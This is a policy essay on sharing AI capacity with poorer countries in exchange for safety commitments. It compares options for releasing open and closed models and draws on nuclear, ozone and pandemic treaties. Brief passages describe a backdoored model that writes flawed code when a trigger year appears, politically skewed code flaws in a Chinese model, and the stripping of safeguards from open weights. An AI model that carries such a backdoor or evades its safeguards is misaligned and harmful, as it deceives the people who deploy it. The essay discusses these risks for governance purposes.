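Another objection is that the most capable open models come from China. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the spread of these models among American companies. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the chairs found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

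The chairs were writing about the United States, but a ministry in Kenya or Bangladesh faces some of the same risks. One is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Having a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that a buyer will find a backdoor.

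Politics may also affect a model's work in ways its developer did not intend. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, and 27% when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. The finding is a good reason to check code from any model.

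A ministry has less reason to fear that a Chinese model will send data to Beijing if the model runs on the ministry's own computers, because it can disconnect them from the internet. It cannot do this with a chatbot on a company's servers. Running the model locally offers less protection if the model is an AI agent that needs a network connection to do its job.

Closed American models also carry risks. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the American export packages as an attempt to make partners dependent on American technology. The US government can force a company to withdraw a closed model, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, but it cannot take back open weights that a hospital has already downloaded.

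A backdoor could do damage for months before anyone noticed, whereas a withdrawal would be obvious. It makes sense to keep untested foreign models, Chinese or American, out of power grids and payment systems, but a tool that helps teachers plan lessons needs less caution. The chairs' proposal for more American open models would help poorer countries more than a ban would, because it would give them another supplier. A ban could even hurt them. If the US government extended it to projects that receive American aid, Sunflower could become ineligible for that aid because it started from a Chinese model.

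### Between open and closed

Governments and companies do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What a poorer country gets | How it limits the danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The full weights, some months late | Defenders get time to prepare | Useless if a rival releases a similar model sooner |
| Release below a capability threshold | The weights of less dangerous models | The most dangerous models stay closed | Someone has to run tests that others trust |
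| Hosted access for accredited researchers | Close study of a closed model on its owner's servers | The owner can watch for misuse and end access | The owner can also end access for other reasons |
| A public model built by several states | The weights, and a say in the languages and data | Governments can test the model before release | It will usually be weaker than commercial models |

The simplest option is to delay the release of a model's weights. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had moved on to newer models. But a fixed delay is the same length whatever a model can do, so six months may be far too long for a model that translates school books and too short for one that can hack into banks.

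A capability threshold deals with that problem if the tests assume an attacker will remove the safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before releasing it. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that the copy still fell short of the company's "high" risk level. An AI safety institute should repeat such tests, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe. The institute would also have to decide how much hacking ability is too much. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% is not enough to decide that, because the score does not measure how well real targets could defend themselves.

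Hosted access is most useful for checking models. A Kenyan team could test a closed model's safeguards in Kiswahili and perhaps study how they work, while the owner kept the weights. Clinics and schools would get little direct benefit from hosted access. To stop companies from excluding their critics, an independent body should accredit researchers, and a company should have to give reasons when it ends someone's access.

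Publicly funded models can serve languages that companies neglect. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model they had trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They also released its code and a description of its training data. Latin American institutions have worked together on Latam-GPT, which Chile launched in February 2026. AFP put the project's budget at about $550,000. Several small states could fund a project of that size together, and a model that cheap is very unlikely to be dangerous enough to keep closed.

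Such a model may also be out of date within a year. If companies released models openly below a set threshold and offered hosted access to those above it, most countries would get better AI than they could build together. States that want to pool their money should spend most of it on data and tests in their own languages, and publish most of these openly.

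## Whether to trade capacity for safety commitments

A linked agreement joins the two kinds of cooperation in one bargain. A poorer country might promise to secure its data centres and report AI incidents, and richer countries would supply chips, training or money in return. Either side could hold back its part if the other broke its promise.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions two ways to justify sharing the benefits of AI. One is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should get some of the gains. The other is that benefits are owed in return for something a country provides. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, a company that develops a drug from a country's plants may owe that country part of the benefits. A country that fails to report an incident may lose its claim to help under the second justification, but not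 under the first.

### What richer countries could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three motives for sharing AI's benefits. Some people want faster growth and better services in poorer countries. Others want these countries to have more control over the technology they use. Governments of countries with leading AI companies may want customers, allies or support for safety rules. Only this last motive leads naturally to an agreement that trades capacity for safety commitments, and it can conflict with the wish for more control, because every condition gives the supplier a say in what the recipient does.

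They also distinguish three things that a country could receive.

| Benefit | Examples | Could the supplier withdraw it? | A common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Cheaper subscriptions, subsidised use of closed models, open-weight models | Yes, except for open weights | Many people lack a good internet connection |
| Resources to build AI | Compute, data, training for engineers | Rented compute, yes. Knowledge and delivered chips, mostly no | Each resource is worth little without the others |
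| A share of the proceeds | Cash, shares in AI companies, payments from a fund | Only future payments | Companies and taxpayers may refuse to pay |

Cheaper access to AI could matter a lot, since a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in January 2025, and $240 a year was at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Cash is the most flexible benefit, because a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. Rented compute is the easiest to attach conditions to, because the supplier can increase it or stop it at any time, but this also gives the supplier the most power to make new demands later.

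Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing the gains from AI could also reduce racing between rivals, since a country that expects part of the winner's gains has less reason to take risks to win. But sharing the technology itself could increase racing if it brought a country that was far behind close enough to compete.

### What treaty proposals offer

Scholefield and colleagues find three incentives in the treaty proposals they review: a place in a joint research laboratory, a share of AI resources, and trade. Under the trade proposal, an international body would certify countries that enforce its safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues cite evidence that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global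 Public Good* (2024), from a meeting of scientists in Venice, similarly suggests making market access depend on compliance with global standards.

A trade penalty would work best against countries that sell AI. Malawi has few AI products to export, so a penalty would mainly make imported AI scarcer there.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set safety standards, check that countries follow them, and help members gain access to AI. A separate agreement would limit non-members' access to the best chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes another proposal, a "Grand Bargain" under which the United States and China would start negotiations at once and establish an agency by 2028. Both proposals borrow from the bargain over nuclear technology.

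### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, such as electricity and medicine. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

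Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology probably explains only part of why so few countries have them, because American security guarantees gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a much stronger reason not to build a bomb.

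Article IV specifies no amount, deadline or supplier. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme relies on voluntary contributions, with a target of roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s, or about €600,000 for each of some 150 countries. It has paid for useful work, such as cancer treatment and pest control, but many members consider it a poor return for giving up nuclear weapons.

Suppliers have also weakened the condition. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008, at American urging, the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against selling to countries that do not accept full inspections. This gave India much of what the treaty offers without a promise to forgo nuclear weapons.

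A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that breaks the rules can lose access to nuclear technology and face UN sanctions, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. North Korea accepted those penalties, announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later. Members still disagree about what the treaty entitles them to. Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment, and the 2015 and 2022 review conferences ended without an agreed text. A vague promise of help in an AI agreement would likewise leave poorer members feeling cheated and richer ones free to make exceptions for countries they favor.

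### The Montreal Protocol's fund

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years. China and India still refused to join because the substitutes were expensive and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

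The fund pays the agreed extra cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Richer members contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group. The fund has approved more than $4 billion since 1991.

Every UN member has joined the protocol, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

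Conditions were unusually favourable for the protocol, which people usually call a success because of these results. A small number of companies made the chemicals, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. Members also stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported that emissions of one type had been rising for years although its production had supposedly ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and the emissions fell.

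Two features of the protocol would suit an AI agreement even without these advantages. It says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on whether they receive the promised money and technology. A country that doesn't receive enough can notify the other members, who must decide what to do and can't start proceedings against it in the meantime. Members have also been lenient towards countries that admit a problem. When Russia, Belarus and Ukraine said in 1995 that they would miss a deadline, the others agreed on a new timetable and supported financial help, while restricting Russia's exports of the chemicals.

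The other feature is that the fund pays for compliance. A converted factory no longer uses CFCs, so a country meets its obligation by accepting the help. A gift of chips does not help a country report incidents. The closest equivalent for AI would be to pay for a small office with engineers who can investigate incidents. If each office cost $300,000 a year, offices in all 41 of the least developed countries would cost about $12 million, a twentieth of what the smaller version of Guterres's fund would spend.

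### Pathogens for vaccines

The WHO is trying to negotiate a bargain in which poorer countries can offer samples of new viruses, which richer countries urgently need. Outbreaks often begin in poorer countries, and vaccine makers need the samples, or at least the viruses' genetic sequences. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing most of its bird flu samples because it expected companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

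Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. As Habibi and Phelan (2025) explain in *Building the Ship while Sailing*, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. But the negotiators left the detailed rules for exchanging pathogen samples and benefits to an annex. No country can sign the agreement until governments adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

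Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that African countries and the EU have proposed rival systems. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO and binding contracts with the companies that use the samples. They differ on who should hold the material and data and when a company's duty to share benefits should begin.

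Negotiators are especially divided over the contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts, which they want included in the annex. The alternative is for the annex to set minimum terms and for the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later. Developing countries were still insisting on binding contracts in September (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). That month an EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, 2026).

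The talks have made some progress. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found delegates from both sides calm and moving closer together, but they had not agreed on basic terms such as which pathogens the system would cover. After a ninth round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) said that governments aimed to finish by May 2027. The annex remains unfinished, and the agreement is not in force.

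Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks the bargain rests on weak leverage. If one country refuses a company a sample, the company can often get the virus or its sequence elsewhere, and restricting information slows the science that everyone needs. He would impose the duty to share when a company asks permission to sell its product, because governments have real power over it then.

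Both points apply to AI. A country should not hold back news of an incident until it receives its chips, because the delay could hurt people everywhere and someone else may report the incident anyway. Governments have more leverage as buyers. For example, a group of health ministries could refuse to buy any medical chatbot unless its developer agreed to report serious faults to them within 24 hours. The pandemic talks show the danger of agreeing on duties first and deciding later what countries get in return.

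### Four premises

The argument for linking capacity to safety has four premises:

- Poorer countries' participation matters to safety.
- Capacity is what these countries want.
- Richer countries can credibly withhold it.
- Someone can check whether the recipients comply.

Poorer countries' participation seems to matter little for controlling frontier models, since hardly any of them host a frontier developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose governing council would begin with only the United States and China. Poorer countries matter more as places where people use AI and where it can fail. A fault that appears only in Hausa will probably come to light in Nigeria or Niger. A developer that wants to avoid strict rules could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, so a country with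 a very large data centre matters more than its income suggests. Poorer countries' participation is therefore much more important for incident reporting than for limits on training, and the United States and China have no good reason to wait for everyone else.

Poorer countries have supported UN resolutions on building AI capacity, and there is plenty of other evidence that they want it. But some might prefer cash, and others care more about having a vote. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing AI may be redundant where the market already spreads it. A country has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a chatbot it can already use for free. Chips and engineers' salaries are a better offer because poor countries can't get them for free.

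The threat to withhold capacity is weaker because a country that loses American compute can turn to China, directly or through WAICO, and nobody can withdraw open weights. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) see US-China rivalry as a major influence on how AI's benefits spread. Suppose one supplier offers compute worth $4 million a year, with duties that cost the country $500,000, and a rival offers compute worth $3 million with no duties. A country that can take only one should choose the first, which is worth $3.5 million after the duties. If the rival raises its offer to $3.8 million, the country should switch.

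Suppliers could agree to set the same conditions, as the exporters of nuclear technology tried to do. China and the United States are unlikely to agree on every condition, but they might agree on a few duties that protect them both, such as reporting an escaped model. Until suppliers agree, the duties have to be light. A country would want to perform some of them anyway, because a secure data centre and an office that investigates incidents protect its own hospitals and banks.

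Some duties are easier to check than others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposed agreements, one of which lists about a hundred ways to verify or enforce its rules. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that treaty proposals depend on tools that do not yet work well enough for governments to rely on, such as meters built into chips. An auditor can check locks, passwords and records of chip use without new technology. A failure to report an incident is harder to detect, because the country itself may not know the incident happened.

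*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes reviewing both sides' promises, including those on capacity-building, and making violations count against a country's international reputation. This is a useful start, but it would not compensate poorer countries for promised chips they never receive.

### Could the help itself be dangerous?

In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Some countries may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

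A modest amount of shared compute carries much less risk of producing a new frontier model. If 200 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, in a year they can perform:

200 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

They would need about four years to reach the EU's threshold for models that pose systemic risk, though better algorithms will shorten the time needed to train a model of any given ability. Misuse of existing models is a more immediate danger. A single chip is enough to strip the safeguards from some open-weight models. But criminals can already rent a chip for a few dollars an hour, so a small, monitored cluster would add little to the danger. A donation of 50,000 chips would need much stricter controls.

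### Conditions and fairness

Under a linked agreement, a clinic in Malawi could lose its AI service because an official in the capital failed to send a report. The countries whose companies create most of the risk would face no comparable penalty. Dennis and colleagues warn that suppliers could also use the link for coercion, by restricting trade in a technology that would have spread anyway and then offering to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

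*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the related complaint that clubs of advanced countries deepen divisions between states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that poorer countries might end up with verification systems they can use but not govern.

One argument for attaching conditions is that some protect the recipient's own people. Another is that taxpayers in richer countries may refuse to pay for chips without them. These arguments justify basic security rules but not unlimited demands. Suppliers should accept the same duty as recipients to report incidents, and recipients should have an equal say in judging breaches, as they have on the Montreal fund's committee. Protective warnings, local-language tests and the incident office should come without conditions, because cutting them off would make everyone less safe. Conditions are therefore best attached to larger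 amounts of compute.

### A clause for shared compute

Suppose a richer country promises a poorer one the use of 200 high-end chips for five years, in a regional data centre that neither government controls. At $2.50 per chip-hour, this is worth about $4.4 million a year. In return, the poorer country accepts three duties.

| Duty | Who checks | After an honest failure | After a deliberate breach |
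|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chips and user accounts secure | An independent auditor, once a year and on one surprise visit | 60 days and technical help to fix the problem | The users responsible lose access |
| Log who ran each job, for what purpose, on how many chips and for how long | The data centre's operator, using its own technical records | A corrected log and training for staff | No new projects until the records are complete |
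| Report serious incidents and hazards within 24 hours of learning of them | A joint panel, which compares reports with those from developers, victims and other countries | Help to find out why the report was late | Loss of part of the compute for up to a year |

Each government would choose one member of the three-person panel, and both would have to accept the chair. The panel would decide whether a breach was deliberate, so the supplier could not declare one on its own and cut the country off. Even if the panel found a deliberate breach, 20 of the 200 chips would keep running for hospitals and other essential services, unless those chips were part of an attack.

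The logs would not include patients' records or the text of prompts. The panel would ask about any job that used all 200 chips for more than a week. Training Sailor2, the South-East Asian language model, would have taken about nine days on such a cluster, so its developers would have had to explain the project, which they could easily have done.

A country must never lose compute for reporting an incident. The penalties should apply only to hiding one, and the panel should treat a high number of reports as a sign that the system works.

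The supplier must also warn the recipient within 24 hours if it learns of a serious incident or hazard involving a model the recipient uses. Before the agreement starts, the supplier must deposit six months' rent, about $2.2 million, with a bank both sides trust. If the supplier cut off access for three weeks, the operator could take about $250,000 from the deposit and rent chips elsewhere.

If the failure lasted more than 30 days, the recipient could suspend the audits and logging, much as the Montreal Protocol protects a country that has not received the help it needs. It would still have to report incidents, because those reports protect other countries that did not cause the failure. It could also take the supplier to arbitration for the rest of the five years' compute, but the supplier would have to agree to arbitration in advance.

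The deposit would be of little use if an American export ban stopped every company using American chips from serving the country. The agreement should therefore let the operator buy replacement compute from anyone, including China. American officials would dislike that term, but it would matter only if they failed to deliver what they had promised.
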